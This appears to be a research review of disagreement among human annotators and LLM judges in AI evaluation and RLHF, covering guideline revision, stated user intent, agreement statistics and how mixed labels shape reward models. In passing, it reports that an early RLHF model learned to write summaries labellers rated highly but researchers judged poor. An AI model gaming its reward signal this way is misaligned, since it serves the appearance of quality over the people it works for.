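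They classified 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 of these (57%) to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. The 57% describes only ratings that were already inconsistent, so it doesn't estimate how many RLHF labels lack a preference. The classification also depends heavily on the content, so inconsistent ratings of generic messages were non-attitudes almost by definition. In a broader set of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, where the same person rated both exchanges in a pair, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%).

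Suppose the developer adds a rule giving full marks to any greeting that offers help. The annotator and everyone else will probably rate the greeting 100 every time. Agreement will rise, and the labels will look like a strong shared preference for helpful greetings, but the rule will have created it. The answer about Kanye West is less clear-cut. A rule against evasive answers would pick out a concern the annotator already had, though a rule in favour of balance might just as easily have produced the opposite verdict.

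This is a prediction from Ghafouri and colleagues' account, since their experiments did not include a clarification. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of annotators opposite rules. If both groups followed their rules equally readily, the new verdicts would be poor evidence of what the annotators had preferred before. That matters if the developer plans to treat the labels as a measure of human values, but much less if the developer only wants people to apply a policy.

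Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistent ratings persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the type of content. Inattention is a simpler explanation, and would mean that clearer tasks and better screening should remove most of the inconsistencies, but these findings make it an incomplete one. It may still play a part, since someone can pass an attention check and then rate a greeting without much thought.

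Ghafouri and colleagues do see a role for clarification when annotators hold stable preferences about different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. In that case the task needs better wording, and it would be a mistake to treat the disagreement as a difference in values.

### When a model settles a contested term

LLM judges tend to choose a winner even where people are divided. When Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge pairs from MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs with diverging human preferences and 73.1% of those with high agreement. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57.3% of the diverging pairs and 64.6% of the high-agreement pairs.

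In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. After a new law prohibited books depicting "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for them. The Bible is a borderline case because it contains passages that could count, but a yes or no from the model hides this and the reasons on each side.

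If staff don't have to discuss what the term means, they get less practice at making such judgments, and the power to interpret it moves from accountable officials to the company that built the model. People who receive the model's answer may not realise that the term had other readings, or that choosing one involved a value judgment. If many institutions use similar models, one reading can become the default, and it gets harder to revisit as records and routines come to depend on it.

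Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the same argument to attempts to clarify rules for LLM judges. They discuss an earlier study in which several models applied the written principles Anthropic uses in training. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit. The earlier researchers proposed refining the rules until the models agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that reasonable people also disagree about humanity's benefit, so making the models converge would create a false consensus.

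The models' disagreement is weak evidence for this, because LLM judges also disagree when they are unstable or make mistakes. People's own disputes over the term are better evidence, and they would continue even if every model gave the same answer. The paper is also mainly conceptual, and it collects examples of the harms without measuring how common they are.

A rubric can specify that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, rather than physically or reputationally harmful. Judges must still decide how much distress is enough, and for some responses the definition won't settle this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this vagueness, as distinct from ambiguity between separate meanings. A numerical threshold would make judges agree on more of these cases, though someone would have to choose the number.

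### What it means if annotators rarely all differ

Even if some disagreement is legitimate, a researcher must still show that particular disagreements did not come from poor guidelines. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to do this for seven datasets of texts and images in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*. They had ten annotators label about 50 items per task, answered the annotators' questions, and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items per task.

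The annotators still disagreed often on some tasks. On a task that involved sorting social media texts into categories, at least four of the five chose the same label for only 44.8% of items. But Ke and colleagues report that all five gave different labels on only about 1% of items across the datasets. They argue that the labels would have varied much more if unclear guidelines had been the main cause of disagreement, and conclude that the remaining disagreements reflect real difficulty in boundary cases.

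This does not follow, because a guideline with two readings would not spread the labels across many categories. Suppose that each reading points to one category and that each annotator is equally likely to adopt either. The five annotators would split 3–2 on 62.5% of the affected items and 4–1 on 31.25%, and would agree by chance on the rest. They would never give more than two different labels. This is the pattern that Ke and colleagues cite as evidence against unclear guidelines.

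Five annotators cannot give five different labels on three of the seven tasks, because one task has two categories and two have three. One of the three-category tasks still has a "no agreement" rate of 1.1%, which can only come from 2–2–1 votes, so the average of about 1% isn't strictly a rate of complete disagreement. The low figure does rule out random guessing on some tasks, since five people guessing at random among the 15 categories for social media texts would all differ on about 47% of items. But careful annotators would not guess at random even if the guideline were ambiguous.

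In Ke and colleagues' example of a boundary case, three annotators categorised a payment to a business called Leisure Tea House as "Food & Dining" and two chose "Culture & Leisure". The guideline listed beverages under the first category and leisure venues such as bars and card rooms under the second, so both applied. Ke and colleagues attribute the split to the nature of the business, which is fair, but adding a sentence about tea houses to the guideline would probably have resolved it.

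The pilot round will have removed some such ambiguities, especially common ones. But a type of case that makes up 1% of the items has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 50. Asking the annotators which clause they applied would be more informative than counting the different labels they gave. The researchers could also add a rule for the disputed type of case and have the annotators judge it again, although agreement after that would not show that the tea house had belonged in one category all along.

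### Choosing one standard

A payments company may need to put the tea house in a single category, and it has good reason to want the same one every time. The practical reply to the arguments above is that a developer may choose a reading if it discloses the choice. In the audit case, the person who ordered the summaries may decide that they should be short.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. They note that institutions also settle ambiguous terms, but usually through recognisable procedures, with identifiable authors and reasons that others can challenge. A developer who followed this practice would publish the rule, say who chose it and which readings it excludes, and keep the verdicts from before the clarification so that others can see how the judges disagreed.

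Stating the choice can also make evaluation fairer. Zhang and colleagues point out that some developers apply a consistent policy to disputed cases, such as refusing if any user thinks the model should refuse, or asking a question when a request is unclear. A judge that isn't told the policy may penalise a model for following it. The WildBench benchmark uses an LLM judge. Of the 50 WildBench prompts they ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Responses that asked the user to clarify an unclear request lost in five of six cases. Telling the judge the policy would let it assess whether the model did what its developer intended.

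Agreement under such a policy shows that judges can apply it, but not that users share the preference behind it. A developer that needs to know both can keep a record of the original disagreement alongside the chosen standard. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model, the component of RLHF that scores responses, to predict both people's average opinion of a response and how much their opinions would vary. On MultiPref it matched people's preferences about as often as a standard reward model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at identifying pairs on which people strongly disagreed, scoring 0.615 against 0.458 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though that is still too low to find most disputed pairs reliably.

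## How much stating the user's intent changes verdicts

Knowing what the user wanted should make judges agree much more if unclear instructions cause most disagreement, but only a little more if most of it comes from mistakes or lasting differences in taste. The most direct evidence comes from *Contextualized Evaluations*, in which Malaviya and colleagues gave judges extra information about the user. LLM judges then agreed noticeably more often, but people only slightly more.

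### Inventing a user for each query

Malaviya and colleagues started with 3,580 queries from five datasets that developers use to compare language models. GPT-4o labelled the queries by what they left unspecified, and a query could have more than one label. It found 76% open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete. Only about 2% were ambiguous in the narrow sense of having several meanings, like "What is a transformer?" The added context therefore mostly supplied missing preferences and rarely clarified what a word meant.

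GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each judged whether a query needed more context, and 1,881 queries received a yes from all three. The models also wrote up to ten follow-up questions per query, each with a set of plausible answers. For each query, the researchers picked one model's list at random and kept only the questions that all three models rated important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then chose a consistent set of answers, one for each question. For a query requesting a five-day Swiss itinerary starting from Basel, the questions covered the budget, preferred activities and whether the user was travelling alone.

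A total of 251 people checked the contexts for 154 of the queries, with three people per query. By majority vote, they judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. The contexts thus describe a believable user rather than the person who wrote the query, and they include a fair number of details that most people thought didn't matter.

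### Agreement with and without the context

The study compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the standard setting, neither the models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it, and in the third, both did. The first two settings give the cleaner comparison because the models wrote their responses without the context in both.

Three people judged each pair of responses, for 100 queries per pair of models, and chose one response or a tie. Five LLM judges covered all 1,881 queries, and no model judged its own responses. For each pair of responses, agreement is the share of judges who gave the most common verdict. With three people, it is 100% if all of them agree, 67% if two do, and 33% if each gives a different verdict. The table gives average agreement.

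| Models compared | People: without → with context | Gain (points) | LLM judges: without → with context | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% → 75.0% | 4.3 | 68.0% → 78.3% | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% → 71.3% | 5.3 | 64.0% → 74.6% | 10.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% → 74.0% | 2.7 | 73.2% → 81.0% | 7.8 |

All three gains among LLM judges are statistically significant, and Malaviya and colleagues mark none of the human ones as significant.

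The percentages look high partly because even random choices score high on this measure. Three people choosing at random among three options would all agree in 1/9 of cases, split two to one in 6/9, and all differ in 2/9, for an average agreement of 63%. The people in this study scored 66–71% without the context and 71–75% with it, so they were not far above chance in either setting.

The published figures imply the following counts for the 300 pairs of responses that people judged in each setting.

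| Human verdicts | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 77 | 93 |
| Two against one | 170 | 175 |
| All three differ | 53 | 32 |

Two people picked at random from each group of three would have disagreed on about 55% of the pairs without the context and 50% with it, so telling people what the user wanted removed about a tenth of their disagreement. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was at most 0.17 without the context and 0.26 with it. This rise is much smaller than the one from 0.27 to 0.64 in the codebook revision by Nakamura and colleagues.

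The rise in human agreement may still be real, since each significance test covered only 100 pairs of responses and could have missed it. Over all 300 pairs, agreement rose by 4.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 if the pairs are treated as independent, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But if the same queries were used for all three pairs of models, the results aren't fully independent and the standard error is probably larger.

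In a July 2025 summary, Malaviya and colleagues say that context significantly improves agreement among both people and AI judges. For people, the only gain marked significant is 8.7 points, for Claude and Llama, when the models had also seen the context. That gain could come from the models' new responses rather than from people seeing the context.

The paper also lists gains of 8.8 to 15.4 points for human judges on pairs where one response met more of the user's stated needs than the other. But the table's row without context, though labeled as human, has the same figures as the LLM judges, so these are not human gains. Even with real human figures in that row, the comparison would be flawed, because the baseline covers all pairs while the rows with context cover only pairs where one response had a visible advantage.

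Even the cleaner comparison changed the judges' task as well as what they knew. The people who saw the context also had extra checks to make. The LLM judges had to choose the better response when they didn't see the context, but when they did, they had to check each follow-up answer and choose the response that incorporated more of these answers and was the most relevant and complete. Judges who all follow a checklist may agree more often than judges who form an overall impression, even if the checklist has little to do with what the user needs.

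The human and LLM results also come from different study designs. The same five LLM judges assessed the responses in both settings, but a different group of people assessed them in each setting, so no human re-judged a response.

### Winners, ties and reasons

A change in agreement is a poor measure of how many verdicts changed. The next table shows how often the majority of judges preferred each model, in the order the models are named, with the share of ties in brackets. It leaves out pairs of responses on which no verdict had a clear majority.

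| Models compared | People, without context | People, with context | LLM judges, without context | LLM judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 40%, 49% (11%) | 41%, 51% (9%) | 39%, 53% (8%) | 54%, 46% (0.3%) |
| Claude, Llama | 59%, 38% (4%) | 46%, 36% (18%) | 47%, 47% (6%) | 45%, 55% (0.6%) |
| Gemma, Jamba | 39%, 54% (7%) | 37%, 50% (13%) | 55%, 39% (6%) | 47%, 53% (0.4%) |

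The context changed the LLM judges' preferred model in all three comparisons, although Claude had led Llama by only 0.3 points. It did not change people's preferred model in any of them. When the models also saw the context, people did switch from Gemini to GPT-4o and from Jamba to Gemma, but those reversals may reflect how well each model adapted its response rather than a change in how people judged.

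Ties nearly disappeared among LLM judges but became more common among people in two of the three comparisons. A person may reasonably find both responses equally unsuitable when neither was written for the user in question. An LLM judge with about nine details to check can nearly always find one on which the responses differ.

Removing ties can by itself raise agreement, because judges with fewer options are more likely to agree by chance. Five judges who choose at random have an expected agreement of 56% with three equally likely options and 69% with two. But ties always made up less than a third of verdicts. If they made up 8% of individual verdicts, as they did of the majority verdicts on GPT-4o and Gemini, expected agreement by chance would be about 64%. Removing them would then raise it by about 5 points, half as much as agreement rose for that pair of models. Ties may have been more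 common among individual verdicts than among majority verdicts, but their removal probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Malaviya and colleagues also asked judges to explain their choices, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about surface features, such as style, tone and length, and those about content, including relevance, correctness and fit with the context. When judges saw the context, the share of explanations based on surface features fell by 5–7 points. Judges may have paid less attention to style, but some of the drop could come from how the explanations were classified. The context could include a preferred length or tone, so a judge who would have written "too long" might instead write that the response ignored the user's wish for a short answer. GPT-4o could then count the same complaint as one about content.

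### When the better response depends on the intent

A study can also choose response pairs for which the user's intent decides the verdict. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples of this kind. In one, the user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other the economics of the pizza industry. The first is better if the user wants verified nutritional facts, and the second is better if they want the economic impact. Each pair appears under both intents, so a judge who ignores the intent will be right half the time.

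Pitis and colleagues give a formula for separating a judge's error into two parts. Let Δ be how much better the first response is than the second for this user, and let Δ̂ be the judge's estimate. If the user's intent is c and the judge guesses that it is ĉ, then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the judge would make even after learning the intent. The second is how far the judge's estimate moves when the guessed intent replaces the true one. Stating the intent reduces the second term to zero if the judge uses it. The two errors can partly cancel out, so the formula gives an upper limit, and stating the intent can make a particular verdict worse.

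The table below shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's preference matched the label in each dataset.

| Examples | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible pairs, one-sentence criterion | 50.2% | 90.1% |
| Reversible pairs, description of the user's situation | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| Responses written for different system prompts | 50.1% | 64.0% |
| Chatbot Arena (people's choices in conversations) | 72.0% | 77.1% |
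| Preference Bench | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless responses) | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| Reward Bench | 82.4% | 82.1% |

Stating the intent changed verdicts a lot on examples the researchers built to depend on it, and little or not at all on most ordinary preference data. The form of the statement also mattered. A one-sentence criterion names the feature to look for, while a description of the user's situation leaves the judge to work out what would help. People who judged 100 of the reversible examples matched the labels 97% of the time with criteria and 95% with situations, so GPT-4 Turbo's lower score with situations is probably not due to bad labels.

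These results measure whether a judge matches a label, not whether judges agree with each other. Two judges who each score 50% could agree on every example if both assume the same kind of user. If each then scores 90%, they must agree on at least 80%, which could be more or less than before. The study therefore shows that stating the intent can change many verdicts, but it doesn't show how much disagreement this removes.

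Some judges barely reacted to the context. Pitis and colleagues told judges that the user was collecting bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the original preferences fell from 72% to 39%, as it should have, while Llama 3 8B Instruct's fell only from 73% to 70%. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a re-judging study should still include a check like this one. Otherwise, a researcher may conclude that the task was already clear when in fact the judge ignored the clarification.

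Personalising requests does not always increase agreement between judges. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges agreed 78% of the time on average (kappa 0.39), and agreement was similar across original, control and personalised prompts, though slightly lower for the personalised ones. Changing the prompts presumably changed the responses too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of what the judges knew. In a related result, Malaviya and colleagues found that for two of their three pairs of models, LLM judges with the context agreed less when the models had also seen it (about 75% rather than 78% for one pair, and 76% rather than 81% for the other). If both responses fit the user well, judges may have less reason to prefer one.

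### Agent transcripts, code and research reports

All of this evidence comes from fairly short responses. There seems to be no published study in which judges assessed the same long agentic work (tasks that take an AI system many steps, such as a software project or a research report) before and after learning what the user wanted. However, studies of agents describe disagreements that a clearer statement of the user's intent might resolve.

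*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had people and an automatic scorer assess conversations between AI agents. One question was whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The scorer counted offers made at any point, but people consistently ignored those made after the other agent had rejected the proposal. Stating whether late offers count would probably resolve this disagreement. Checking only whether the people agreed with each other could easily have missed the ambiguity, because they interpreted the question the same way.

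In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled 32 records of agents doing software engineering through a visual interface. They agreed on all 32 about whether the agent had got relevant information from the running program, but on only 2 about whether it had made a mistaken diagnosis. Many of the disagreements about the stages of the work were about the difference between "not observed" and "unknown". A later review of 110 differing entries changed 17 of the original labels and produced final ones, but it didn't measure how often the two reviewers would have agreed under a better definition.

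Other studies fix an unclear instruction without measuring the effect. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people classified 536 failures of multi-agent systems and had particular trouble agreeing on when an agent was repeating itself or had stalled (kappa 0.37). The researchers wrote an explicit rule for that category but calculated agreement only from the initial labels. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped four samples because the user's request was unclear and four more because several labels were defensible. Dropping such samples makes a benchmark cleaner but removes the cases where a second round of labeling would have been most informative.

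A procedure in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) does repeat the labelling. Four LLM annotators classify errors in agent records, and if their average kappa is below 0.75, the system edits the categories and has them label again. But each round samples only five records, and the annotators also deliberate and build up shared rules and examples. The procedure stops once it reaches its targets, so a lucky sample can end it early. Similarly, Arize's *Agent Evaluation* describes a study in which three human experts disagreed about coding agents' work 10–30% of the time and converged only after hours of debate, which may have involved persuasion as well as clearer criteria.

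For research reports, the nearest comparison is in *ReportLogic* (2026). Zhao, Huan and colleagues had an LLM turn general criteria, such as whether the evidence is sufficient, into questions and examples for each pair of reports. They say this reduces ambiguity and gives more accurate judgments than general descriptions. But the method specifies the rubric rather than the user's intent, and the LLM sees both reports before it writes the criteria, so the criteria could favour one of them.

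In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (0.35). The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for models trained on the labels. Telling the experts who each report was for could raise agreement if some of them disagreed only because they imagined different readers.

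Stating requirements doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts either. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents meet simulated users' requirements. GPT-6 Luna voted three times on whether an agent's work met each requirement, using the same evidence each time. Its votes split on 9 of 36 decisions about work by GLM-5.3 and 6 of 73 about work by GPT-6.1 Sol. The two agents produced different evidence, so the gap between those rates may have little to do with the judge. Without a comparison in which the judge didn't know the requirements, the splits also don't show how much stating them reduced disagreement.

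The time reviewers need may be one reason nobody has run the full comparison. In *Counsel* (2026), people took about 20 minutes to review one record from a customer-service benchmark and 30 minutes for one from a coding benchmark. Three people reviewed each of the first 15 records, but only one person reviewed each record after that. At those speeds, having three people judge 100 records twice would take 200 to 300 hours.

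## Revising labelling guidelines during preference data collection

Developers who train models on human preferences already pay for a lot of judging. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used thousands of hours of labellers' time to build one training set of comparisons between summaries. Developers also revise their instructions during labelling. RLHF projects should therefore be a good source of before-and-after comparisons of judgements, but developers rarely publish any, largely because labellers usually move on to new outputs after a revision.

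### The working cycle

Preference data collection starts with a pilot batch. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries of Reddit posts themselves. They then hired a few labellers to do the same, discussed the disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group. That group practised on a shared set of comparisons. After some of these, the labellers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

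The researchers then checked how often labellers agreed with each other. Most comparisons in the main batches went to a single labeller, but 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which made it possible to compare their answers. The researchers also occasionally judged comparisons themselves to see how often each labeller agreed with them.

Researchers and labellers then discuss the cases where labellers disagreed. In one Reddit post, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary says she has doubts about her bridal party and about trying on dresses, though she never quite says the latter. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first summary and three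 chose the second. The instructions ranked six qualities of a good summary by importance, with faithfulness to the essence of the post first and accuracy third. They gave no firm rules for trading these qualities off, which labellers were supposed to learn through practice and feedback.

After the discussion, the researchers can revise the guideline, for example by adding that a false statement is worse than an omission, which would favour the second wedding summary. Stiennon and colleagues revised their guideline when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. They told labellers to care less about smooth sentences, because the human-written news summaries had started out as bullet points.

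Finally, the labellers either judge the pilot outputs again or move on to new ones. Only judging the old outputs again allows a true before-and-after comparison, and it works best on outputs that nobody has discussed. Labellers who have just talked about the wedding summaries know which one the researchers prefer, so they may agree with the researchers the second time regardless of the new wording. When Stiennon and colleagues had discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed on about 95% of them, compared with 65–80% otherwise. A researcher could avoid the problem by discussing only half of the splits and putting the other half into a later batch without comment.

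Labelling teams have practical reasons not to re-judge old pairs after revising the guidelines. Judging an old pair again costs as much as judging a new one, and it adds no new comparison to the training set. Most pairs also have only one label, so they have no earlier agreement rate. Clarifications also tend to arrive piecemeal. Stiennon and colleagues answered questions in a chat room, during office hours and on video calls, so the labellers' understanding of the task could change without a new version of the guidelines.

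Comparing agreement across successive batches is a poor substitute for re-judging the same outputs, because the outputs change along with the guideline. Stiennon and colleagues retrained their models between batches. The researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing an early model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same later model. Agreement can therefore fall from one batch to the next even if the guideline has improved.

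### Agreement in three early projects

Stiennon and colleagues worked so closely with their labellers because an earlier project had disappointed them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave a labelling company instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Low agreement made it hard to control label quality, and the model learned to write summaries that the labellers liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

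In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to a much wider range of requests, with about 40 contractors. They amended the instructions when these proved confusing or inconsistent, and as they worked out what they wanted to measure. For example, they first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the output. They asked instead about narrower features, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. This revision would have suited a re-judging study, but they report agreement rates only for the project as a whole.

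Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, deliberately gave crowdworkers few instructions. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They also chose their regular workers for the quality of their conversations with the model, without checking whether the workers' verdicts matched anyone else's.

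| Project | Instructions | Whose verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Detailed, with feedback | Labellers and researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| | | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| | | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Detailed, revised during the project | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| | | Labellers who did not | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
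| Bai and colleagues | Light | Crowdworkers and researchers | About 63% |

The choice of labellers and outputs, rather than detailed instructions, could account for nearly all of the gap between the two projects' agreement rates of 63% and 77%. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement within their own project ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers and hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient labellers and easiest comparisons. Choosing between two short summaries of the same post may also be easier than choosing between two replies in an open-ended conversation.

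The projects also selected labellers differently. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their lowest performers, while Bai and colleagues did not filter for agreement. Ouyang and colleagues screened the labellers who supplied their training data, aiming for roughly 75% agreement with the researchers' judgments on a test. A second group of labellers, who didn't take this test, agreed with each other more often than the first group did. So selecting labellers for agreement with researchers does not reliably make them agree more with each other.

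Agreement rates also depend on how a project handles ties. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of responses as better, worse or the same. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%. When the researchers counted only pairs with a winner, agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%. Those figures add up to 83.5%, so one group or the other must still have called some of the remaining pairs ties. The published rates imply that leaving out every pair that either group called a tie would give about 92% agreement. Stiennon and colleagues left out all such pairs when they compared labellers with researchers.

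### Two reported improvements

Two smaller projects report agreement before and after a change, though neither collected preferences for RLHF. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan et al., 2024) studied how Llama models complete harmless sentences about people with names from different ethnic groups. Two people sorted each of about 21,500 responses into categories such as "answer", "refusal" and "harmful refusal", and a third settled any disagreement.

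The guidelines were written only after part of the data had been labelled. For one model, Llama 2-Chat 7B, the two annotators disagreed on about 8% of the responses labelled before the guidelines existed and about 3% of those labelled afterwards. If both batches had the same mix of categories as the model's responses overall, alpha rose from about 0.81 to 0.93.

But the two batches contained different responses, and the annotators had more practice by the second. If they had relabelled a few hundred of the early responses, they could at least have ruled out that the later ones were easier.

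The disagreements give some support to the idea that guidelines helped. In 93 cases, the annotators were divided between "partial answer" and "failure to answer". The guideline separates these by whether the model added anything new or merely repeated the prompt, which should settle many such cases. Guidelines would probably help less with stereotypes, because annotators have to recognise a stereotype before they can apply a rule against it. One response said that someone called Tanaka was busy with "his job as a ninja". An annotator with an East Asian background considered this harmful, but a North African annotator did not flag it.

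*TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), the other project, repeated this cycle several times. Professional annotators judged AI summaries of interviews and council meetings. In each pilot round, two annotators did every task, and the researchers then compared their verdicts, gave each annotator individual feedback and revised the guidelines. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.1 to 0.3 after further training on three questions: how central a topic was to the dialogue, whether a sentence was factually consistent with the dialogue, and how relevant a summary was.

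The feedback, practice and new guidelines came together, so it is impossible to tell from the rise how much each contributed. The annotators' written explanations are more informative, because annotators had to say why they marked a sentence as factually inconsistent. The researchers learned from these explanations that some annotators were penalising sentences because the summary was incomplete or off topic. Neither was supposed to count, so the researchers could correct the misunderstanding directly. They could not have told from the label "inconsistent" alone whether an annotator had misread the dialogue or the question.

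Part of the later improvement in agreement came from changing the categories. Several rounds of feedback did not produce high agreement on relevance, which was scored from 1 to 5, so Tang and colleagues merged scores of 1 and 2 into one group and 3 to 5 into another. Two annotators who gave a summary 3 and 5 then counted as agreeing, although neither had changed their score. Even on the merged scale, kappa was only 0.25 for the interviews and 0.37 for the council meetings.

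### Labels made under the old guideline

After revising the guidelines, a developer has to decide whether to keep, redo or drop the old labels. Stiennon and colleagues kept them, and trained each new reward model on every label collected so far. The roughly 10,800 comparisons used for their first reward model still made up about a sixth of the data for the last one.

The researchers knew that labellers' standards might drift as they graded. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and human-written ones, and tracked how often labellers preferred each kind. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check would detect a general shift towards one kind of summary, but it could miss changes that cancel out. For instance, if labellers became stricter about errors and more forgiving of omissions, the rate might not change.

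Tang and colleagues corrected old labels without having the annotators start again. They found that many disagreements about factual consistency arose because an annotator had wrongly marked a sentence as inconsistent. The researchers reviewed the annotators' explanations without knowing which model had written each summary, removed the labels that did not fit their definition, and had a second reviewer check every decision. This takes less work than relabelling everything, but reviewers who look only at sentences marked as inconsistent will not find errors that the annotators missed.

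Adding a category partway through labelling causes a further problem. Chehbouni and colleagues added "harmful answer" only when they reached the responses of an older Llama model, and then used it for a few Llama 2 responses too. Any harmful answer labelled earlier would have had to go in another category. Ouyang and colleagues had similar gaps in their data because they changed their questions during the project. Labellers marked 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as "ambiguous", but the test set has a figure only for "intent unclear", also 7.9%. The matching figures do not show that labellers understood the two questions the same way.

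Dropping data is simplest, but it can hide the disagreement. The original release of the HelpSteer2 preference dataset dropped the high-disagreement items that Zhang and colleagues later restored. Leaving out such items raises the dataset's agreement rate even if the guideline is no clearer. It also means that a reward model is not trained on the cases people find most contentious.

### Mixing old and new labels

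A reward model gives each output a score, r. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a share q of the labels for a certain kind of pair favour A, the model fits them best when

r_A − r_B = ln(q / (1 − q))

Now suppose that a share w of those labels were made under the old guideline. The model is not told which guideline a label came from, so it learns from the average:

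q = w × q_old + (1 − w) × q_new

In the audit case, let A be the complete summary and B the short one. Suppose the new guideline says that the managers need short summaries, and only 10% of the new labels favour A. The table shows what the reward model would learn from different mixtures of old and new labels.

| Old labels favouring the complete summary | Old labels as a share of the data | All labels favouring the complete summary | Score difference |
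|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 50% (old guideline was vague) | 50% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 80% (old guideline favoured completeness) | 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 80% (old guideline favoured completeness) | 70% | 59% | +0.36 |

If the old guideline was vague, its labels weaken the model's preference for short summaries without reversing it. If the old guideline favoured complete summaries, an even mix of old and new labels leaves the model almost indifferent between two summaries, even though labellers would have had a clear preference under either guideline. With 70% old labels, the model favours the complete summary, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the labellers ignored the revision.

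This suggests keeping labels made under a vague guideline but redoing those that the new guideline would reverse. Stiennon and colleagues found that labels made with little confidence were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, which supports the first part. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help either. Neither result concerns labels made under contradictory instructions.

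Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers who produced their training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but reversed this order for the final evaluations. The researchers explain that the second order reflected what they really cared about, but that training a model to follow it raised difficult questions, such as when the model should refuse a request. They therefore used it only for evaluation, which avoided mixing the two standards in the reward model but meant that the training labels did not fully represent the researchers' aims.

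Bai and colleagues combined two standards in one reward model. Workers had chosen the more helpful response in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data predicted the workers' choices with about the right confidence, while one trained on both kinds of data was slightly underconfident. Mixing standards may have caused this, but the two sets of conversations also differed a great deal in content. A reward model can often distinguish a request for help from an attempt to elicit something harmful, but when the same kind of request appears under two versions of a guideline, the request doesn't show which version applied.

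### Whether higher agreement improves training

Revising guidelines takes time, and the aim of RLHF labelling is to train a good model. Bai and colleagues' reward model chose the better response in 86% of a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, even though their workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. Another group had reported that humans averaged 75% on the same comparisons. A large enough set of labels can contain a consistent pattern even when the individual labels look unreliable.

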